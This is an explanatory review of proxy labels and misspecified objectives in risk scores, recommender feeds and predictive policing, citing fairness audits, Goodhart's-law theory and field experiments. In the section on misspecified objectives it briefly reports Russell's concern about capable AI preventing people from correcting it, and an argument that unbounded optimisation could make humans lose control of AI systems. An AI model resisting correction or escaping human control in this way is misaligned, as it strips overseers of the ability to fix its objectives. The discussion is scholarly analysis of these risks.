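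Measures of how often a model's positive predictions are right were the most sensitive to wrong labels. Demographic parity, which compares how often the model selects people from each group, was the least sensitive, but this is a poor reason to prefer it. Because demographic parity doesn't use the outcome, wrong labels cannot affect it, and it cannot show whether the model selected the right people.

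The ranges describe the worst case, which real errors seldom match, and extra assumptions make the ranges narrower. For data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of re-offending, Fawkes and colleagues reproduced limits that Fogliato and co-workers had derived by hand in 2020. Those limits assume that everyone recorded as re-offending did re-offend. When Fawkes and colleagues also assumed that the errors did not depend on any personal characteristic except group, they got much narrower ranges and a single exact value for the false negative rate. That precision came entirely from the added assumption, so they advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and check which ones most affect the result.

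### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test that needs less information about the label. In psychological testing, a depression questionnaire has *discriminant validity* if the answers do not mainly reflect something else, such as anxiety. To pass Coston's test, a model must predict acceptable proxies for the target better than it predicts an impermissible outcome, such as race.

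The test first converts the model's scores into separate probabilities for each outcome, using cases set aside for the purpose. It then measures the loss, which is how far those probabilities are from what happened. A model passes only if there is strong evidence that the loss is higher for the impermissible outcome. Failing is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

Coston applied the test to a model that uses law school applicants' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict their first-year grades. The acceptable proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender but failed it for race, which it predicted better than any of the three proxies for 91% of students. A second model, designed to remove information about race, also failed.

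Part of this result may come from how common each outcome is. In these data 93% of students are White, whereas about half have above-median first-year grades by definition. After the conversion, a score made of random numbers would give every student a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Its average log loss, a standard measure of error, would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades. Race would be the best predicted outcome for most students, and the score would fail the test despite containing no information about race. Coston argues that the conversion removes the effect of such differences, but it does not seem to do so completely.

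A measure that doesn't depend on how common an outcome is still supports the concern about the first model. A randomly chosen White student has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-White student 89% of the time, compared with 63% for first-year grades. The case against the second model is weaker, because its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than first-year grades did (0.16).

The COMPAS scores also failed. The acceptable proxy was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. The result for age was clear, but being under 25 is the less common outcome, which makes it easier to predict by this measure. The result for race was very close, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston stresses that passing would not have made re-arrest a good proxy for crime.

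The test would not detect the fault in the invented hospital. The model there predicts cost perfectly, so if the hospital regards high cost as an acceptable proxy, the model will pass the test for group. Patients in group B will still have five conditions where those in group A have four. The test can detect a model that mainly predicts race, but label bias can do harm even when the model does not.

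### What the label cannot reveal

All these methods need information that the label does not contain. If patients in group B cost $4,800 on average, they may have three conditions at $1,600 each or 2.4 conditions at $2,000 each. The cost records are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help. A critic can fairly object that a correction replaces a visible flaw in the data with a guess about the missing information.

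The best reply is that training on the uncorrected label is also a guess, because it assumes, usually without saying so, that a(g) is the same for everyone. Mikhaeil and colleagues argue that an explicit model at least lets people see the assumption, vary it and report how the predictions change. The invented hospital could do this for a group B patient with a predicted cost of $8,000 when comparing them with a group A patient whose predicted cost of $9,000 implies 4.5 conditions.

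| Assumed spending per condition in group B | Conditions of the group B patient | Who is sicker |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 5.3 | Group B patient |
| $1,600 | 5.0 | Group B patient |
| $1,800 | 4.4 | Group A patient |
| $2,000 | 4.0 | Group A patient |

To make this choice, the hospital only needs to know whether spending per condition in group B is below about $1,780. A review of a few hundred patients' health might settle that, but the patients would have to be typical of those the system scores. *proxymate* (2026), which sets out checks for proxy outcomes, warns that a correction fitted to an unrepresentative sample can leave the bias in place or make it worse.

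How useful the reply is therefore depends on what other evidence is available. For diabetes, blood tests on a representative sample give a narrow range of plausible corrections. For crime, no comparable test exists, and Mikhaeil and colleagues consider the true rate unobservable. The model with the neighbourhood feature may then do better at one end of the plausible range of ρ, and the model without it at the other.

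## Formal analyses of the label as a misspecified objective

The hypothetical hospital that predicted costs perfectly had no mistakes in its records. One can treat cost as a faulty measurement of illness and try to correct it. Another view is that the developers asked for a prediction of cost and got it, but should have asked for something else. On this view, the label is part of the instructions, so more accurate records will not help.

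*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem in AI as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning, and points out that ordinary classifiers have this problem too. One of its examples is a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. Because most driving is routine, a model that copies people slightly better on wide roads can get a better average score than one that is far better at avoiding rare hazards. This kind of failure can occur even when every recording of human driving is accurate, and it can persist even with unlimited data and flawless training.

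### Russell's case against fixed objectives

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes a "standard model" of AI in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. It makes sense to call people intelligent for achieving their own objectives, but a machine has only the objectives people give it. Outside games and laboratories, people can rarely state what they want completely and correctly. Russell concludes that the standard model is a mistake because deploying a machine with a fixed objective is irrational when there is a significant chance that the objective differs from our own.

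Russell says that statisticians use the standard model when they minimise an expected loss, so his criticism of that model also applies to risk scores. The squared error (r(X) − L)² has no term for doubt about whether L was the right thing to predict. A developer may be quite unsure that spending is a good stand-in for need, but the trained model does not reflect that uncertainty.

A developer who thinks spending and chronic conditions are equally good labels could handle that uncertainty by training on a mixture of the two. Russell accepts this approach when nothing more can be learned about the true objective, but not when further evidence could arrive. Hospital staff could find such evidence, for instance if nurses notice that the programme keeps enrolling people who don't need it, but a fixed score stays the same until somebody retrains the model.

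A modest version of Russell's criticism applies to a spending model. People may pick an objective for convenience and then treat the model's scores as if they measured the goal. Few developers would claim that their loss function captures everything they care about. They use a fixed objective because the training algorithm needs one. Russell's main worry, about general-purpose AI capable enough to stop people from correcting it, doesn't apply because a spending model cannot resist being switched off.

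### Three levels of specification

Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels for describing a system's purpose. The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical full description of what the designers want. The *design specification* is the objective they build in. The *revealed specification* is what the system does in use. The health-care spending algorithm fits this scheme well.

| Level | The spending algorithm |
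|---|---|
| Ideal | Find the patients whom the care programme would help most |
| Design | Predict each patient's total medical spending this year with as little error as possible |
| Revealed | Scores that track spending closely for Black and White patients, while Black patients are sicker at the same score |

The design and revealed specifications nearly match, so the trouble lies between the ideal and the design.

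The scheme is less useful for telling a misspecified objective from a data error, because the same code can fit either description. The model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes has a misspecified objective if its design specification is "predict whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes". If the specification is "predict diabetes, using these records as evidence", the objective is correct and the error is in the records.

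Rudner and Toner also expected specification problems to do little damage in simple, narrow applications, where people would often detect them quickly. The spending algorithm was about as narrow as these systems get, but hospitals were already using it when outside auditors found the problem.

### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a formal account of when an incomplete objective does harm. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The person's utility in state s is U(s). The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum value.

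A robot keeps changing the world on the person's behalf to increase its objective, the proxy utility. This proxy depends on only J of the L attributes.

Their Theorem 1 shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one of these attributes were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy further, so the state could not have been final.

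Their example is a website that recommends content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. The robot might then take the world through these states:

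| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy utility | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.8 | 6.8 | 2 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective helps the person at first. Because the constraint uses squares, giving up a little diversity allows a large increase in revenue when revenue is low, but a much smaller one when it is high. Once all four attributes reach 5, further trades make the person worse off, but the proxy keeps rising, so someone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. The final step raises the proxy by 4% and destroys about a fifth of the total value.

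The damage stops at 14.1 when the floor is zero. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which it can be as large as you like. First, for every level of utility u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor for optimising the proxy to eventually leave the person with utility of u or less, however low u is.

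Suppose a site can raise revenue from 9 to 9.9 by cutting well-being from 0 to −10, to 9.99 by cutting it to −20, and so on. Revenue can always rise a little further, but the total value of the two falls from 9 to −0.1 and then to about −10. If revenue instead rose by one point for every point of well-being lost, the total would never change. The set would then not be compact, because the site could keep trading forever without lowering the total. The theorem therefore depends on trades that get worse as they continue, which seems realistic for many things people value.

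### Ranking people and changing the world

The spending algorithm's risk score ranks existing patients. It doesn't move resources from one attribute to another, so the algorithm is not a straightforward case of Theorem 2, even though its proxy includes cost and leaves out health. A high score does not by itself make a patient sicker or more expensive.

*Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection processes, which search through options and pick those that score well, from control processes, which steer the world as they go, as a thermostat does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot is a controller. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, likewise consider the robot model better suited to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards.

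The difference matters because the proof depends on the robot being able to lower an omitted attribute to gain something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, every gain in a suitable proxy is also a gain in utility.

The formal analysis differs from the hospital case in a second way. Its proxy correctly measures some of the attributes the person values but omits others. The hospital replaced need with medical spending, a different quantity that partly tracks need but is not a component of health.

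One could try to make the theorem apply by treating each patient's health as an attribute and the programme's places as the limited resource. Patients whom the label overlooks would then get no places, much as omitted attributes end at their floors. This describes what happened at the hospital reasonably well, but the floor here is the care those patients would have had without the programme. A bad ranking can therefore waste at most the benefit the programme could have achieved, which may be large for the patients concerned but is not unlimited.

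The theorem fits better where predictions change what people do, as in recommender systems. For a score that only ranks people, the relevant mathematics concerns the effects of selecting the top of a list.

### Selecting on the extreme of a proxy

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide what is now called Goodhart's law into four effects:

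- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the thing you want.
- *Extremal*: selection leads to unusual cases, where the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds.
- *Causal*: whoever uses the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks its link with the thing they want.
- *Adversarial*: other people with aims of their own exploit the proxy.

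Causal and adversarial effects require someone to change something in the world, but regressional and extremal effects require only a threshold on the proxy M (M ≥ c), which is how hospitals and tax agencies use scores.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional effect with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest effect to beat, because you can use Bayes' rule to discount the proxy.

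A trained model already does part of this discounting. Its score is the average label of similar people, so random noise in individual labels largely cancels out. Any part of the gap between label and target that the features can predict remains:

r(x) = E[T | X = x] + E[L − T | X = x].

The first term is the predicted target and the second is the predictable gap. People can get a high score through either.

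Suppose that predicted need and the predictable gap are unrelated, and that each follows a bell curve across patients, with standard deviations of 4 and 3 points respectively. The score then has a standard deviation of 5. The table applies the hospital's two thresholds, the 55th and 97th percentiles, to this invented population. All figures are distances above the average.

| Patients selected | Score | Part due to need | Part due to the gap |
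|---|---|---|---|
| Top 45% | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Top 3% | 11.3 | 7.3 | 4.1 |

The stricter threshold makes the scores overstate need by much more. But it also selects needier patients, so being stricter isn't counterproductive here, unlike in the website example. Ranking patients by need itself would have found a top 3% averaging 9.1 points above the mean, instead of the 7.3 found using the bad label.

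Gaps between groups also matter more under strict thresholds. Suppose two equally large groups have the same distribution of need, but the label raises everyone's score by one point in group A and lowers it by one point in group B. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 4, group B gets 39% of the places when the programme takes the top 45%, but only 24% when it takes the top 3%. An auditor who looked only at the looser threshold would badly underestimate the effect of the same bias at the stricter one.

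El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps are between the measure and the goal, that is, on the tail of the gap's distribution.

Majka and El-Mhamdi extend this to gaps that are related to the goal. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is what you want and ξ is the gap. If both are bell-shaped, and G varies more than ξ, then for a high threshold m

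E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of G, b the variance of ξ and c their covariance. With the numbers from the invented hospital (16, 9 and 0), this comes to 0.64m, so need keeps rising with the threshold. They call this case benign, although it has a drawback. Among the people selected, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, so the order of names within a very short list carries little information.

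In their other main case, the gap has a heavy tail, and large gaps tend to occur where the goal is low. The most extreme proxy values then come almost entirely from the gap, and selecting on them eventually drives the goal to its minimum. At a hospital, the very highest bills would then belong mostly to patients with little need of the programme, such as those doing well on one extremely expensive drug.

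These results depend on the tail of the gap between medical spending and need, which nobody can measure without a measure of need. Spending itself is lopsided, and in the audit, patients with scores in the top 5% went on to cost about seven times as much as those at the median, but this doesn't show how the gap behaves in its tail. The results also describe what happens as the threshold rises without limit, whereas the hospital set its threshold at the 97th percentile.

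In the retraining experiment, the top 3% of patients by predicted cost had 3.5 times as many active chronic conditions as expected in a random sample of the same size. The top 3% by predicted conditions had 4.9 times as many. If conditions are a fair measure of need, cost was clearly the worse label, but selecting on it was still much better than selecting at random. This looks like a regressional effect, not the strong form of Goodhart's law.

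Extremal effects are harder to rule out. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was built for. A model of the link between spending and need could fail similarly if researchers fitted it mostly to ordinary patients, because the programme selects very unusual ones. Comparing the label with a better measure of need would therefore be more informative among the highest scorers than across the whole population.

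### Does better prediction make things worse?

Some writers on AI safety expect a misspecified objective to do more harm as systems get better at pursuing it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that misspecification is inevitable in general-purpose AI and that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation will start to cause harm. It concludes that without a limit on optimisation, humans are liable to lose control of such systems.

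A risk score can at best predict its label perfectly. When that label is the wrong quantity, predicting it more accurately can help or harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues described cases where extra features made predictions of the target worse. In the tax experiment, greater accuracy helped. Ranking returns by the true over-claimed credits instead of the predicted ones narrowed the racial gap and found more under-reported tax per return.

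If the label is a misspecified objective, accuracy on it is weak evidence for or against a model, so developers need not prefer a less accurate one.

### Building human trade-offs into training

A system's objective includes a loss function as well as a label, and the loss function usually weights all mistakes equally. In slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell used image classification to criticise this practice, since some misclassifications of a photograph are far more offensive than others. The obvious remedy is to give worse mistakes more weight during training.

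Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that training a model on a loss that weights some errors more heavily than others can backfire. Their leading example is a neural network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case is much worse than raising a false alarm, so they weighted pneumonia 99 to 1. They trained one group of networks on the weighted loss and another on an ordinary loss, then applied the weight to the second group's predictions. They ran each version five times and judged both by the weighted loss.

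The networks with ordinary training had an average weighted loss of 0.749, about 7% lower than the 0.805 for networks trained on the weighted loss itself. They also did about 6% better on the human objective of classifying cases well. For three other chest conditions, the weighted loss was 1.4% to 6.2% lower with ordinary training, although for two of them the quality of the final classifications did not differ on average. In two tests on everyday images, the weighted loss was 15% and 27% lower, but the classifications improved by less than 1%. The comparison used each network's best result on the test data at any stage of training, which overstates how well both methods perform.

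Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two things that training does. It teaches the network to tell X-rays apart, and it teaches the network what to answer given what it can tell. With only two classes, if q is the true chance of pneumonia, the best answer under a 99-to-1 weight is

p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q).

Under the weighted loss, a 1% chance becomes 50%, a 5% chance becomes 84% and a 50% chance becomes 99%. The predictions for patients at 5% and 50% are then close together, so a network trained this way gains little by learning to distinguish them. An ordinary loss keeps them far apart. The adjustment is still needed at some point, because training on the weighted loss did better than ordinary training with no adjustment.

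This is evidence against a simple version of the misspecification reading, in which a system always improves when its training objective gets closer to what people want. The evidence covers only image classification, and Autor and colleagues say they did not address fairness, changing conditions or sequential decisions. Under their theory, weighting could still help if the early stages of learning are very easy.

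Every network in the study learned from the same labels, so the results do not show that the choice of label is unimportant. The method also could not correct for a bad label. In the formula above, p always rises with q, so the adjustment changes how many people fall above a given threshold but not their order. If a model gives one patient a 6% chance of high spending and a sicker patient 4%, no weight on missed cases will rank the sicker patient first.

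A hospital also cannot safely train on spending and adjust for need later unless someone first measures how the two are related, which is a fact about the health system. The 99-to-1 ratio, by contrast, is a value judgement that people already know, so they can apply it at any time.

The study may apply more directly to systems that serve several purposes. A hospital that cares about chronic conditions, avoidable emergencies and cost could train one model on a combined label, or train three models and combine their scores. Autor and colleagues did not test this choice, but their results give some reason to try separate models first. The hospital could then change the weights without retraining.

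## Field evidence where predictions change what people do

A social media feed's predictions affect the outcomes they predict more than a hospital's risk score does, because they determine which posts people see, and so what people reply to, whom they follow and what authors write next. Crime predictions can work in a similar way, since police find some crimes only where they patrol. Either kind of system can create a *feedback loop*, in which its predictions change the data developers later use to train or evaluate it.

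### How a feed ranks posts

A feed usually has far more posts available than anyone will read, so the platform has to put them in order. Its models predict how likely a user is to respond to each post in various ways. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A typical ranking formula adds these predictions together:

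score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(watch) + …

The company chooses the weights, w. In the invented example below, a like always counts for one point.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| An insult aimed at a politician | 10% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.85 |

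The predictions are the same in both columns of scores, but the order reverses.

Engagement is a proxy label for whatever the feed is supposed to provide, such as posts that users value. It contains very little data error in the ordinary sense, because the platform has an almost exact record of who replied to what. But people reply both to posts they love and to posts that infuriate them, and even a perfect log of replies does not distinguish the two. It is therefore more natural to read the failure as a misspecified objective than as data error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theory of over-optimisation used a content website as its example, call recommendation perhaps the clearest case of harm from a misspecified objective. They list clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation among the results.

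Three claims about feed ranking need separate evidence: that users dislike the posts that rank highly, that ranking changes what users and authors do, and that it changes what people believe. A feed could annoy people without changing their politics, and the reverse is also possible.

### What users say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether users wanted the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets in each user's algorithmic timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets, shown in random order rather than in their original timelines. Comparing the two sets controls for whom users chose to follow, which earlier studies of emotional posts had often failed to do.

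The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17 SD. But when users were asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the recent tweets (0.06 SD). They rated the algorithm's choices lower only among political tweets (−0.18 SD).

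So users did not, on the whole, dislike what Twitter ranked highly. The evidence supports a narrower claim about political posts, where the difference was modest. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and people may judge tweets differently when rating twenty of them in a survey than when scrolling through a feed.

The reason the algorithm selected so much hostility is less clear. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment on the same platform, in which political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Both findings could be true if the platform gives more weight to particular kinds of engagement that hostile posts attract, though neither study tested this.

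Milli and colleagues also simulated a different label by re-ranking each user's tweets according to the user's own ratings. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People may sincerely want to read insults about their opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by favoring the less hostile one, the timeline became much less hostile without showing users more from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user, half of them chosen because the engagement algorithm ranked them highly, so a real platform might do better.

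Other attempts to build feeds from stated preferences have produced moderate gains. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people approved of 56% of the posts in feeds based on interviews about what they wanted, compared with 50% in a baseline feed. Feeds based on a structured form produced no reliable improvement, so the result depends heavily on how people are asked. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults who designed feeds for imagined people, recommends using stated preferences alongside engagement.

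Changing a feed to benefit society can make it worse for its users. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave people feeds with more constructive posts or more reliable news, and these users reported slightly worse experiences than a control group (−0.038 SD). The decline came mainly from the feeds that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes.

### Time spent and accounts followed

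The evidence that ranking changes users' behaviour is much stronger. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first during the 2020 US election. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that participants who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time than the average monthly user, whereas those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut the time by about a fifth.

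The alternative feeds that Stray and colleagues tested reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. These results fit the idea that companies tune their algorithms to keep people on the platform but don't always succeed. If X was trying to maximise time, it had missed an easy improvement. Engagement over the next few seconds is only a proxy for whether someone will keep using the site.

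The effects of ranking can also persist after the ranking stops. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in 2023. The algorithmic feed showed more posts from conservative accounts and political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58% fewer from news organisations.

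Among people who had used the chronological feed before the experiment, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm ended up following a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Because of these new follows, people who had been switched to the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts even in the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts they followed.

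Researchers observed this feedback loop in the field. It also complicates the comparison by Milli and colleagues, because the accounts people follow may partly reflect what an algorithm showed them years earlier. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that a chronological feed is therefore not a clean record of users' own choices.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Authors can respond to a ranking too. Facebook provided the best-known example when it changed its objective for all users in early 2018. Metz reported for CNN Business, from internal documents, that users had been commenting, liking and sharing less during late 2017. Facebook responded with a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", which gave different points to likes, comments and other responses and accounted for how the people involved knew each other.

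Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, publicly gave a different reason. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he said he wanted people to see more from friends and family, and he cited research suggesting that content from brands and publishers did less for users' well-being. In the terms of the hospital example, well-being was the goal and the points were the label.

The Wall Street Journal (2021) later obtained internal Facebook documents describing the results. According to Columbia Journalism Review's account of that reporting, Facebook's researchers concluded that the change was making the feed "an angrier place". Publishers and political parties had started to write more outrageous and sensational posts because these drew the comments and reactions that the formula rewarded. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* summarises a 2019 report in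 which unnamed parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India complained that the new formula had forced them to be more negative.

Jonah Peretti, who ran the media company BuzzFeed, made a similar complaint to Facebook in 2018. He described a post that had set readers arguing about race, while news videos, and articles about self-care or animals, had trouble reaching an audience. He also wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

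Manheim and Garrabrant would call this an adversarial effect. Before 2018, a comment from a cousin may have been a good sign of a meaningful interaction. It became a worse sign once publishers had a reason to start arguments between relatives, and better records of comments would not have helped.

The evidence is suggestive but has some obvious weaknesses. Facebook changed the feed for everybody, so there was no control group, and politics may have been getting angrier anyway. Peretti's company depended on Facebook traffic, as the Journal pointed out, and political parties have a strong incentive to blame someone else for their negative campaigning. Gizmodo, which published many of the ranking documents, described them as unfiltered but fragmented. Facebook defended the change and attributed partisan divisions to history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes,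 blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the formula for polarisation in general, but it doesn't explain why parties in several countries, and the company's own researchers, described the same change in what people posted.

### Political attitudes

The randomised experiments isolate a feed's effect on its readers much better. Most of them measure *affective polarisation*, which is hostility towards people who support the other party. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

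In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed increased political content on Facebook by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, and reduced uncivil content by 43%. After three months, it had made no significant difference to affective polarisation, political knowledge or people's views on issues. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds also had no significant effect on polarisation, but it reduced people's knowledge of the news.

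In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, part of the same project, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether "echo chambers" make people more extreme. They reduced posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% of the feed and found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes among 23,377 users.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out a problem with the chronological-feed experiment. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the control group's feed changed partway through the experiment. The paper estimates that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in that period.

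This weakens the finding that Facebook's algorithm shows less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. The finding may still hold, because the gap between the two feeds was larger than the estimated effect of the emergency changes, although the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. The null result on attitudes is also harder to generalise, because the experiment compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily made safer, and nobody outside the company knows exactly when most of the changes took effect.

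A second difficulty is that switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching people on X from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no effect on their political attitudes, much as on Facebook. Switching people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative. For example, 25% of those switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation.

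This is decent evidence that X's ranking changed some beliefs, but weaker evidence about engagement as a label. The algorithm may favour conservative posts because they attract replies, or because the platform's owner prefers them. The effect also comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment, and they could react unusually strongly to an algorithm.

Newer experiments have changed the ranking instead of switching it off. Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension pushed them down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group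 did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. How often users liked or reshared posts did not change significantly.

Stray and colleagues used a similar method with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives that they and other research teams had designed. One alternative ranked compassionate or well-reasoned posts higher and toxic ones lower, and another added news from 95 credible sources.

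Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings for their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people became cooler towards their own party. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, or support for partisan violence.

| Experiment | What changed | Length | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
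| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources on Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile political posts on X | 10 days, with changes for 7 | About 2 degrees in either direction, towards the other party |
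| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on three platforms | Up to 6 months | 1.5 degrees less between the parties |

The null results and the positive ones conflict less than they seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, but the average effect Stray and colleagues found was less than a quarter of that size. The interventions also had different aims. A chronological feed on Facebook reduced uncivil posts but increased political and untrustworthy ones, and these changes could have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues instead removed hostile posts directly.

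The positive results are still fragile. Stray and colleagues examined ten main outcomes, and the result for polarisation was significant only at the 5% level, so on its own it could be a fluke. It is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues got a broadly similar result. But Piccardi and colleagues ran their follow-up survey the day after the experiment, so it doesn't show that the effect lasts. They also compare a shift of two degrees with about three years of growth in American polarisation, which makes the effect sound bigger than it is because the yearly growth is small.

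Together, the experiments are evidence that ranking can slightly change how people feel about their political opponents and, on X, what they think about some current issues. They don't support the stronger claim that engagement ranking is a major cause of polarisation, but they can't rule it out, because each experiment changed the feed for a small group while authors kept writing for everyone else. If ranking does most of its harm by changing what politicians and journalists post, as Facebook's documents suggest, comparing two groups of readers would miss most of that harm.

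### Patrols and recorded crime

Predictive policing systems divide a city into areas, forecast crime in each from past police records, and recommend where to patrol. The label is recorded crime, which, like re-arrest, depends on police activity as well as on what people do. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, describes biased arrest data as a proxy problem that turns into a feedback loop, and adds that the communities most affected have the least access to ways of correcting it.

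In the suspected loop, police have recorded more crime in one neighbourhood, perhaps because they used to patrol it more. The system therefore sends more officers there, and they come across offences that would have gone unnoticed elsewhere. Those offences enter the records and raise the next forecast for the neighbourhood further.

Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated predictive policing of drug crime in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?*. They ran a published version of the PredPol algorithm on police records and compared the areas it chose with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. The estimates showed drug use across much of the city, but the algorithm kept choosing areas where police had already recorded many drug crimes. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar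 rates. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would discover 20% more crime in the chosen areas, the algorithm's forecasts for those areas rose further above its forecasts for other areas.

No police officer followed these recommendations. The 20% was an assumption, and a survey of drug use is an imperfect measure of drug dealing, which may be more concentrated than use. Drug crime is also close to the worst case for this kind of label.

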